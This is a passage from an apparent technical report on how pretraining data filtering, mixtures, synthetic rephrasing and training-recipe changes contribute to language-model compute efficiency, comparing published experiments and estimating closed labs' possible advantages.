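A company also needs a way to choose positive examples without using much compute. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested candidate texts by adding them to the last 10 billion tokens of a nearly finished model's training, much as Meta did with its decay phase. Each test took 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Their final positive examples included textbooks, instruction data, highly rated web pages and synthetic lessons. They also used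 fastText, which could score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPUs.

### Choosing the mixture

After filtering, a developer decides how much of each source the model will train on. If a source has U unique tokens and makes up a fraction w of a run of D tokens, the model trains on each of the source's tokens wD/U times on average. For instance, if an encyclopedia of 50 billion tokens has a weight of 3 percent in a run of 10 trillion tokens, the model trains on it six times.

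*OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a fully public training run with a simple data mix. The corpus has about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 percent of them from the web and the rest from code, mathematics and scientific papers. The developers sampled each source in proportion to its size. The web text combines FineWeb-Edu with DCLM-Baseline, the corpus that the DataComp-LM team built with its best classifier. The developers did not remove pages that appear in both, so those pages get extra weight.

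To test whether carefully chosen sources help, Li, Fang and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The 22-task average rose from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text was C4, but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 when it was the well-filtered DCLM-Baseline. Apparently DCLM-Baseline already contained most of what these tests required. However, the tests mainly covered language understanding, and the team added code and mathematics when it trained its largest model.

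Sampling weights can also vary from page to page. In Meituan's sampling formula, a page's quality counts for 60 percent and how much it adds to the diversity of the corpus counts for 40 percent. The three largest subject areas make up 26.5 percent of the resulting corpus, compared with 48.2 percent of FineWeb-Edu.

### How much better filtering helps

Each row of the next table is a set of models that one team trained with the same recipe on different corpora. Besides the corpora already described, the table includes FLUX, from the 2026 paper *FLUX* by Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, and a high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC.

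| Team | Parameters | Training tokens | Measure | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 350 billion | MMLU | FineWeb 33; FineWeb-Edu 37 |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | MMLU | FineWeb-Edu 37.3; DCLM-Baseline 50.8 |
| Su and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Average of 10 tests | FineWeb-Edu 53.2; DCLM-Baseline 57.0; Nemotron-CC 57.8; its high-quality subset 60.1 |
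| Wang and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 100 billion | Average of 9 tests | FineWeb 42.3; FineWeb-Edu 44.6; Ultra-FineWeb 45.9 |
| Gowtham and colleagues | 3 billion | 60 billion | MMLU | FineWeb 29.9; DCLM-Baseline 32.0; FLUX 32.1 |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 3 billion | 200 billion | Average of 10 tests | FineWeb-Edu 44.3; Dolma 3 45.3; Nemotron-CC 45.7; DCLM-Baseline 46.3; CuraWeb 48.1 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the teams used different models and tests. In every row, the team's own corpus scored highest, but other teams' tests did not always produce the same ranking. NVIDIA found Nemotron-CC slightly better than DCLM-Baseline, but Meituan found it slightly worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared several corpora on 12 benchmarks, and DCLM-Baseline scored 13.8 and Ultra-FineWeb 13.0.

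Some of these experiments give a direct estimate of the compute saved. The model trained on FLUX needed 39 billion tokens to match the average score of a model trained on 60 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. DCLM-Baseline gave better scores after 138 billion tokens than FineWeb-Edu did after 276 billion, a gain of more than 2. FineWeb-Edu needed 38 billion tokens to reach the MMLU score that Matrix, an older corpus, reached after 300 billion, a gain of nearly 8. All three comparisons keep model size fixed, so they somewhat overstate the gain, as some of the learning-rate experiments did.

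The gains also depend heavily on the test. CuraWeb's lead over DCLM-Baseline was 8 points on MMLU but less than 2 on average, and it scored slightly lower on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu had lower perplexity than one trained on FineWeb on scientific papers (23.4 against 32.3) but higher perplexity on Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8). Filtering with a classifier that favours school lessons will naturally help most with questions like those in school exams.

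Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the gains. Li, Fang and colleagues removed the MMLU questions and answers they found in DCLM-Baseline and trained a new model on the remaining data. It scored 52.7 on MMLU, compared with 51.8 before the removal.

### Strict filters and repeated data

The strictest filters leave too little unique text for long training runs. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline each discard about 90 percent of the text, and according to Su and colleagues, about 80 percent of what they keep is near-duplicates. That leaves about 0.2 trillion unique tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 1 trillion in DCLM-Baseline. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take about 75 passes through FineWeb-Edu's unique text or 15 through DCLM-Baseline's.

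To keep more text without losing quality, NVIDIA's team scored each page with three classifiers and used the highest rating. In a test on 13 snapshots, this method labelled 25 percent of the tokens as high quality, compared with 11 percent for the DataComp-LM classifier alone, and gave a slightly better average score. The finished corpus, Nemotron-CC, has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion tokens of synthetic text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Over ten tests the difference was only half a point, and the two models differed in more than their web text.

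The best filter therefore probably depends on how much compute a developer plans to use. Wang and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu gave better HellaSwag scores than FineWeb after 8 billion tokens, but worse scores on HellaSwag and several other tests after 380 billion. In NVIDIA's runs of 1 trillion tokens, the small high-quality subset beat the full corpus by 2.3 points. The subset has only 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly half of them synthetic, so a run of 15 trillion would repeat it about 14 times. NVIDIA used a weighted version of the full corpus for its long run and did not test the subset at that length.

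Li, Fang and colleagues found more consistent rankings. They compared ten ways of curating data at several scales, and the scores of models with 1.4 billion parameters correlated at 0.956 with those of models with 6.9 billion. But they also enlarged the pool of text for the larger models, so that at every scale it contained about 57 times as many tokens as the training run. The experiments therefore show that tests on small models can identify good text, but not what happens when a long run uses it up.

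Repeating training text helps at first, but Su and colleagues cite research by Muennighoff and colleagues that found diminishing returns after about four passes. Mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to repetition, because each expert sees only part of the text and can memorise it more easily. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) gives a limit of about two passes for these models, but attributes it to practitioners' experience.

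Better training settings can make repeated data more useful. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, a 300-million-parameter model began to overfit after too many passes, learning the training text too closely and doing worse on new text. Larger models did not solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

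The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which makes it harder for a model to memorise text. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, more than 30 times the usual 0.1, for the two largest models. With the best value for each size, results kept improving as models got larger. The standard recipe would have needed 2.1 times as much text to match the largest model's loss.

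Averaging the predictions of five such models, which differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training text, increased this factor to 3.75. The team estimates that the factor would approach 5.17 as the number and size of the models increased indefinitely. When the team distilled eight models into a single model the size of one of them, it kept 83 percent of the improvement.

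These methods need less text but more compute. Training 1.4 billion parameters on eight passes through 200 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOPs, roughly 1,100 times as much as one pass over the same text with a model sized by Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens. The experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, while OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra. If a company has found settings that work at that scale, outsiders could easily mistake the benefit for the effect of a better corpus.

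### Rephrased and synthetic text

Developers can also have a language model rewrite good text, so that a new model trains on the same facts in different words. Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and to turn high-quality pages into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. Rewriting the low-quality pages raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.5 to 54.0. In another test, replacing four of eight passes through the best pages with rewritten versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. The team did not check the rewritten text for factual errors.

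Moonshot ran a similar test for Kimi K2. According to Tramel's summary, training once on each of ten different rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite. Both methods use the same number of training tokens, so the comparison supports variety over repetition, although generating ten rewrites takes more compute than generating one.

Niklaus and colleagues tested more kinds of rewriting. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half original and half rewritten. A model trained only on DCLM-Baseline scored 13.8. Of eight existing prompts, only the one that produced varied questions and answers led to a clearly better score, 14.6. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1. The team also wrote its own prompts. Models trained on pages rewritten as mathematical problems scored 15.3, and those trained on pages rewritten as tables,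 FAQs or tutorials scored between 14.3 and 14.8. The benchmarks included school mathematics and questions about tables, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format of the tests.

A large generator was usually unnecessary. In the same experiments, mathematical problems generated by a 1-billion-parameter model gave a score of 15.3, and those from a 27-billion-parameter model gave 14.8. Even when the new model had 6.2 billion parameters, increasing the generator from 1 billion to 12 billion added only 0.2 points. However, a 270-million-parameter generator was too small, and one complicated prompt benefited from a 4-billion-parameter generator. For ordinary rewriting, a company with a secret frontier model may therefore have little advantage over anyone with a good small model.

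Generating text requires only the forward pass, so it takes 2 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. The total is therefore

C = 6ND + 2N_g·D_g

where N_g is the size of the generator and D_g the number of tokens it writes. Tramel applies this to Nemotron-CC. Writing 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 15 percent of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model once on the whole corpus.

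Including the compute used to generate synthetic text reduces the calculated gain. According to Tramel's figures for BeyondWeb, a method from the data company DatologyAI, a model trained on 23.2 billion tokens matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an older public corpus. The gain is 7.8-fold when only training compute is counted. With generation included, it falls to 6.9-fold for a 3-billion-parameter generator and 5.8-fold for one with about 8 billion parameters. None of these figures includes the compute used to train the generator. The gain also looks larger against RedPajama than it would against the best current web text.

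Synthetic text has limits. Shumailov and colleagues found that models lose rare knowledge and become repetitive when each generation learns only from the previous one's output. Later work that Tramel cites found that keeping real text in the mixture prevents this. Kang and colleagues, whose study the lecture also describes, found that a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text made training 5 to 10 times faster, but rephrased text alone did no better than web text. Synthetic textbooks caused problems in large proportions.

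### What closed laboratories probably do differently

Closed laboratories almost certainly use the same basic steps. OpenAI reported that it filtered GPT-3's training data with a quality classifier and removed near-duplicates. Penedo and colleagues note that Meta filtered Llama 3's private corpus with a classifier trained on a language model's ratings, a method they later copied for FineWeb-Edu. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a more recent company pipeline for 20.7 trillion tokens of web pages, code, PDF documents and synthetic text. The pipeline scores each document on several aspects of quality and uses an extra classifier to remove advertisements and menus line by line.

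The large companies can test many more versions of these steps. The FineWeb experiments took about 80,000 GPU hours in total, which would cost $200,000 to $240,000 at the rental prices in Tramel's lecture. A frontier developer could easily afford hundreds of such studies and could run them on larger models. This has very likely produced better filters than the public ones, but no one has published a measurement of how much better they are.

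The sources probably differ more than the methods do, though the evidence varies:

- **Private crawls.** OpenAI and Anthropic run their own web crawlers, and OpenAI lists GPTBot as a source in its EU filing. Neither company has shown how much useful text this adds to Common Crawl.
- **Licensed text.** The same filing confirms that OpenAI has licences covering text, but gives no quantities.
- **Purchased text.** The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, because a court order describes how it bought and scanned millions of books.
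- **User data.** OpenAI confirms using data from ChatGPT and Codex. Its filing covers every stage of training, so the data may have gone only into post-training.
- **Expert-written text.** InstructGPT shows that OpenAI has long paid people to write examples for post-training. None of the filings or court rulings discussed earlier gives an amount for pretraining.

It is also unclear how much compute these sources save. In the DataComp-LM experiment, adding books and other selected sources to well-filtered web text slightly lowered the model's scores. But that model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on only 29 billion tokens, too few to exhaust the supply of good web pages. Extra text is worth more in longer training runs, where it reduces repetition. If a company has 4 trillion unique tokens of good web text and plans to train on 20 trillion, it will go through the text five times.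 Another 2 trillion tokens from private sources would reduce this to about 3.3 times, below the point at which Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition begins to lose its value.

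## Experiments that divide the gains between data and recipe

Published estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually do not separate better data from better training methods. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, argues that a large part of the estimated progress comes from better data. Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, wrote mostly from experience, without detailed evidence.

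Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs far better than Llama 2 despite a nearly identical architecture and training set-up. He attributes almost all of the difference to the training data, which included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. By "better" data he means data closer to the tasks people want models to do or, more cynically, closer to the tests. Qwen3's corpus was also bigger, so some of the gain may come from more text rather than better text. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell data written or labelled by people, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Part of that money pays for reinforcement learning tasks, which pretraining experiments don't cover.

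Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason to take the argument seriously. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the later model's training about a million times as efficient. Their designs look too similar to explain a gain that large. However, some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

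Millidge proposed training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both an old and a new corpus, with the same compute every time. He expected the data to matter more but said he might be missing something. Patel and Han ran a very similar experiment a year later. In the meantime, Gundlach and colleagues had measured the effect of the recipe alone.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one. They trained every version on text from C4, with 20 tokens per parameter, and tried at least three learning rates for each. The table shows how much more compute each older component needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

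| Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each block | Normalisation before each block | 1.87 |
| SGD (plain gradient descent with momentum) | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | 1.09 |

Position encodings give the model each token's position in the passage, and activation functions are the non-linear steps inside the feed-forward blocks. The choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered in these short runs, and the team did not vary its Transformers' initialisation.

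These gains did not multiply when the team combined them. The "retro" Transformer reverses four choices at once: the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the fitted loss curves showed it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than in a Model T because the rest of the car is built for a different engine. Replacing a single part therefore makes that part look more important than it was historically.

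The size of the shortfall is uncertain. When the team compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the retro model was 2.7 times less efficient, which is much closer to the prediction. The shortfall from 21.7 to 7.9 in the comparison with the LSTM is not independent evidence, because the product of 21.7 includes the same four changes and the shortfall is about the same factor, 2.7, as for those changes alone.

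### Extrapolating to 2023

A gain of 7.9 is far below the 22,000-fold improvement that an earlier statistical study estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by scale. Because the Transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's, its advantage grows in larger runs. They extended both lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a leading model's compute in 2023, and got a total gain of about 3,360. It has three parts:

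- 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer
- 3.7 from changing the balance between parameters and tokens, as the Chinchilla paper recommended
- 2.6 from everything else

The last item includes a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, a figure the team took from other papers. All the newer Transformer components they tested together account for the remaining factor of about 1.3.

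The total depends heavily on the extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and took roughly 10^17 FLOPs to train at 40 tokens per parameter, so the lines extend five orders of magnitude beyond that. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the study for a similar extrapolation. The two exponents differ by only 0.026, and if the true difference were 25 percent larger or smaller, with the measured losses at 10^16 FLOPs unchanged, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000. Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure, in their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference.

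The experiments also do not show that data explains the remaining gap, because the team did not vary the data. The statistical estimate is 6.5 times the current total, and the team lists data selection as one possible reason, along with tokenizers, untested innovations and errors in the exponents. From other research, they guess that better datasets contributed a factor of up to about 3, but they consider this too uncertain to include in the total.

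Untested settings, which the team calls "golden" hyperparameters, could also change the comparison. Researchers long thought SGD much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until recent work found settings that left only a small gap. With the right settings, LSTMs could also perform better than expected, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a series of models shows any progress. In one of the paper's extrapolations, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but shows no progress relative to ordinary Transformers because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

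### How much the Chinchilla correction was worth

The factor of 3.7 comes from a calculation, without any new training runs. Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla paper's formula for loss as correct:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They converted the 2020 rule for dividing compute C between N parameters and D tokens into the same units:

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

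Putting these values into the formula gives the loss of a model that follows the old rule. With the best split, the compute needed to reach that loss is

C′ = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

and the gain is C/C′. It is about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOPs, 1.2 at 10^20 and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. At 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs, the compute used for GPT-3, it reaches 11.

But OpenAI did not follow the rule closely for GPT-3. For that model's compute, the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI used 175 billion and 300 billion. By the same formula, an ideal split between parameters and tokens could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule most developers used.

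This gain is hard to classify as coming from either data or algorithms, because a developer can get it without cleaner text or a new training method but needs enough text to train a smaller model for longer.

### Crossing six years of recipes and corpora

Patel and Han varied both the recipe and the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an open model recipe and a public corpus to represent the methods then available. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in optimizer, position encoding, normalisation, activation function, initialisation and learning-rate schedule. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOPs and scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They repeated runs with different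 random seeds to reduce noise.

At 10^19 FLOPs, newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and newer recipes gave a gain of 3.7. This result is the strongest direct support for Millidge's claim. The gain from recipes includes the effects of far more than initialisation and schedules.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOPs are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText can supply that many tokens without repetition, so a shortage of data does not explain why the older corpus did worse. But because the experiment is so small, it does not capture a large advantage of newer corpora, which is that they are big enough for much longer runs.

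### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the data and recipe gains are mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variance in benchmark scores. If so, the compute gains should multiply. Suppose a model's score is

score = a + b · ln C + d + m

where a and b are constants, d is the effect of newer data and m the effect of a newer recipe. The extra compute that an old model would need to match both improvements is then

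e^((d + m)/b) = e^(d/b) · e^(m/b)

or 12.0 × 3.7, which is about 44.

Patel and Han's own yearly rates do not match the figure of 44. They found a gain of 1.51 times a year from data, 1.24 times from recipes and 1.57 times when both advanced together. Over six years, 1.57 times a year compounds to about 15 times, about a third of 44.

The 88 percent figure is compatible with this shortfall because it mostly reflects the size of the two separate effects. For example, four models might have gains of 1 with the old data and old recipe, 12.0 with only the data new, 3.7 with only the recipe new, and 15 with both new. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, adding two separate effects explains about 94 percent of the variance among these models. A high percentage therefore cannot show that the gains multiply.

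In this four-model example, the credit given to data and recipe depends on which improvement is counted first. Newer data give a gain of 12.0 with the old recipe but only about 4 with the new one. The new recipe gives 3.7 with old data and 1.25 with new data. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about nine-tenths of the joint gain if they are counted first, and just over half if the recipe is.

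The shortfall may be a measurement artefact. Benchmark scores for such small models are noisy, and the joint rate may have come from fewer combinations than the separate ones. If scores rise with compute at different rates for different combinations, b is not constant and no single multiplier describes the gain. But Gundlach and colleagues also found overlapping gains in a different experiment with a different measure, so multiplying separately measured gains is risky.

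### A contest with the data held fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition, running since 2024, to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs and a model with at most about 124 million active parameters. The starting point imitates the smallest GPT-2. The contest provides unusually good evidence about the recipe because every record comes with its code and training curve. The data stay the same, so better text cannot explain the faster times.

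The records reduce the FLOPs needed to reach the target by a factor of nearly 30, or about 1.6 a year over the seven years from GPT-2 to 2026. Architecture changes contributed the most. Faster software that performs the same arithmetic has added only about 10 percent since the contest began, probably because the starting code was already efficient.

Replications of GPT-2 provide a separate, rougher estimate of the gains from data. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion tokens, which suggests a threefold to fourfold gain. For the smallest GPT-2, the gain is around tenfold. But OpenAI seems to have gone through its corpus about ten times, and it did not yet know how to balance model size against the number of training tokens. So better text of the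 same quantity probably accounts for a factor of only 2 to 4 over the whole period, though this is little more than an informed guess because the details of GPT-2's training are uncertain.

### Why the results differ

The next table compares the three sources of evidence. The gains are totals for the periods shown.

| Evidence | What varied | Measure | Largest training compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
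| Gundlach and colleagues | Transformer components, 2017–2023 | Loss on C4 | About 2 × 10^17 FLOPs | 1.33 for four components together |
| Patel and Han | Recipe and corpus, 2019–2025 | Ten benchmarks | 10^19 FLOPs | 3.7 from recipe, 12.0 from data, about 15 jointly |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Recipe, 2019–2026 | Loss on FineWeb | Under 10^19 FLOPs | Nearly 30 |

The 3,360-fold total from Gundlach and colleagues is consistent with Patel and Han's result because most of it comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, and Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer. For the later period, Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that data may have contributed more than the recipe. They report a factor of 1.33 for the components they tested and guess that data contributed a factor of up to 3.

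The speedrun is harder to reconcile with the other two. At its rate of 1.6 times a year, recipes would have improved by a factor of about 17 over six years. That is more than Patel and Han's gain of 12.0 from data and nearly five times their gain from recipes. If that rate is taken at face value, combining it with the lower estimate for text quality reverses Millidge's conclusion.

Part of the difference comes from tuning. Contestants have spent two years fitting every setting to one model size and one target loss, and the contest's founder has said that some of their innovations are unlikely to work for larger models. A general-purpose recipe such as OLMo 2's has to work at many sizes and for much longer runs. Patel and Han's experiment may therefore understate how much a small model can gain from a recipe designed for it, while the speedrun overstates how much of that gain would carry over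 to larger models. However, the contest's track for models of about 350 million parameters shows only slightly smaller gains, so at least some of the innovations still work in somewhat larger models.

The choice of measure matters even more. Patel and Han used benchmarks because corpora can't be compared fairly by loss, but a model may score higher on benchmarks because its training text closely matches the questions.

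### Why benchmarks may favour filtered text

Developers of public corpora, including Ultra-FineWeb, usually choose their filters by benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) explicitly selects data to match benchmarks. Its method embeds benchmark training examples and web pages as vectors, ranks the pages by similarity, and trains a classifier to choose similar pages from the whole corpus. In over 500 training runs, the selected text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over the lightly filtered pool.

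The team achieved those gains without using any test questions to select the data, but the resulting models lost some ability outside the targeted tests. When the team selected data for 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat those trained on conventionally filtered data on the original ten. Selecting data for benchmarks can therefore produce broadly useful training text, provided the benchmarks are varied.

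Stricter data selection can also raise benchmark scores while making loss worse. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected by a quality classifier. Stricter selection generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but it did not always improve the models' predictions of the high-quality text that the classifier had learned to recognise. With some sets of high-quality examples, the strictest selection made those predictions worse than training on the unfiltered pool did.

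They explain this by the way the classifier ranks pages. It prefers a page that is common in the high-quality set and rare in the ordinary one, so the score depends on the ratio of two probabilities:

r(x) = p_high(x) / p_low(x)

A page typical of both sets gets a low rating, even if it would help the model predict much of the high-quality text. The selected pages tend to resemble only the most distinctive part of the high-quality set, which is also the part closest to the benchmarks. Filtering could therefore appear to have failed in an experiment that measured loss on the whole set, while Patel and Han's method would show a large gain.

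Leaked test questions could add to the effect. According to *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a French and English model family, the DataComp-LM classifier rates benchmark questions highly. If a developer keeps only the top 5 percent of pages, a leaked question that passes the filter will appear about 20 times as often in training. But removing known MMLU questions did not lower the DataComp-LM team's score, so leaks probably account for only a small part of the gain in that case.

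Filtering also helps less as compute increases. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that keeping the top 3 percent of text worked best at 10^20 FLOPs, and estimates that keeping the top 30 percent would work best at 10^23. This was true even when no text was repeated. Patel and Han themselves expect the data gain to shrink for frontier models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text and may train on up to 100 times as many tokens as Chinchilla's ratio recommends.

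In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters of varying strictness to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, then trained models for many passes over the unfiltered text and each filtered version. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest average loss on three cleaner corpora. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters than without filtering at every training length they tried. Larger models could even benefit from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

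Developers are still far from having enough compute to do without filters. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text might start to outperform text selected by a common filter at about 10^30 FLOPs. That is 10,000 times the 10^26 FLOPs that Kaplan gives as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. They also measured loss, which tends to show a smaller benefit from filtering than benchmarks do. Frontier developers still have good reason to filter, but the 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOPs probably overstates how much compute the same improvement in text would save in their largest runs.

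### Why small models undervalue stability

Recipe gains may have the opposite bias. Patel and Han credit model design mainly with making larger runs possible, drawing on Millidge's later essay *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). One of his examples is QK-norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares.

Attention multiplies a query vector by a key vector for each earlier token, then applies an exponential function to the results to set each token's weight. The model can concentrate on a few tokens by making these vectors longer, which spreads the results further apart. The exponential magnifies the differences, and with low-precision arithmetic the numbers can become too large or too small to represent. The risk increases with scale because each result is a sum of more terms in a larger model. QK-norm prevents the vectors from growing without limit.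 It hardly changes the loss of a small model, so an ablation at that size would show a gain factor of about 1, but according to Millidge it is vital for stable training at large scale.

An ablation of the optimizer has the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.67 for AdamW over SGD with batches of 64 passages of 128 tokens, or about 8,200 tokens. They found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer trained with SGD once a batch exceeded 128 passages. Meta's batches for Llama 3 405B grew to 16 million tokens. If SGD cannot train a model under those conditions, the 1.67 figure is a poor measure of what a better optimizer is worth there. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), also by Millidge, makes the more general point that SGD with momentum is among the optimizers that fail at scale, and that large runs also need carefully scheduled learning rates and batch sizes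 to keep training stable.

Some improvements also save more compute as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues assign mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that estimate gains of about 7 at 10^22 FLOPs and 20 at 10^20. The gain grows with compute in both papers, but their estimates differ too much to give a reliable curve. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the 3,360-fold total to nearly 12,000-fold if nothing else changed.

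Small experiments therefore probably overstate the saving from better text and understate the contribution of the recipe. No one has published a crossed experiment at 10^23 FLOPs or above, so it is unclear whether data would still contribute more than the recipe at that scale.

### From public recipes to private ones

All of these experiments compare public methods with older public methods, so they cannot measure a company's secret advantage, which is the difference between its methods and the best public ones. At most, they indicate how much a given kind of improvement has helped in the past.

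That record makes a very large secret gain from initialisation or learning-rate schedules unlikely in small models. All the recipe changes that Patel and Han tested, over six years, gave a factor of 3.7, so a private schedule or initialisation that gave a factor of 5 at the same scale would have to outperform all of them combined. In a large run, however, a private method could give a much larger gain by preventing a failure or making a larger batch usable.

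Data leave more room for a secret advantage. Public developers achieved a 12-fold gain, by Patel and Han's measure, using text that anyone can download. Private developers can add books, licensed archives and the results of many more filtering experiments. But OpenWebText was a small, simple corpus and much easier to improve on than Ultra-FineWeb, so a company that began with today's best public text is unlikely to gain another factor of 12 from the same kind of work.

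Outsiders may also overestimate a company's total advantage if they multiply the separate gains they suspect. If a secret corpus alone gives a factor of 3 and a secret recipe alone gives a factor of 2, the two together may give less than 6. If they overlap in the same proportion, on a logarithmic scale, as Patel and Han's yearly rates, the combined gain would be about 3.6.

Even published frontier recipes use many methods that Gundlach and colleagues did not test in these ablations. An online comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists several from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including a compressed form of attention, new ways to balance the work among experts, and training the model to predict several tokens at once. It also lists MuonClip, the optimizer Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Some of these methods mainly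 reduce memory use or prevent instability, so a small test of training efficiency might show little benefit from them.

The "golden" settings that Gundlach and colleagues could not rule out are a particular concern because their final experiments took just three days on eight V100 GPUs, an older type of chip. A frontier company can search far more widely, and at larger scales, where a bad setting wastes much more compute.

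A company could settle the question for its own models with four training runs, testing its own recipe and a public one on both its own corpus and a public one. At 10^22 FLOPs per run, the total would be 4 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 1/2,500 of a 10^26-FLOP run. The results would show how large each advantage is and how far the two overlap, without revealing any settings or documents. Davidson has called on AI companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress because outsiders need it to judge how fast AI could improve without more compute.

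## Estimating efficiency from outside when token counts and sources are missing

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run a crossed experiment like Patel and Han's on GPT-6 or Claude, because it requires the private training recipe and corpus. Outsiders have to compare finished models instead, using each model's ability, its release date and the compute its developer probably used. Most well-known rates of "algorithmic progress" come from such comparisons, and they range from a factor of about 3 a year to about 60.

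### Two observational methods

The more direct method is to track, over time, the least compute anyone has needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Suppose the first model to reach a certain score took 10^25 FLOPs, and two years later a developer reached the same score with 10^24. The requirement has fallen tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year. A researcher with several such records can fit a line through them and read the rate from its slope.

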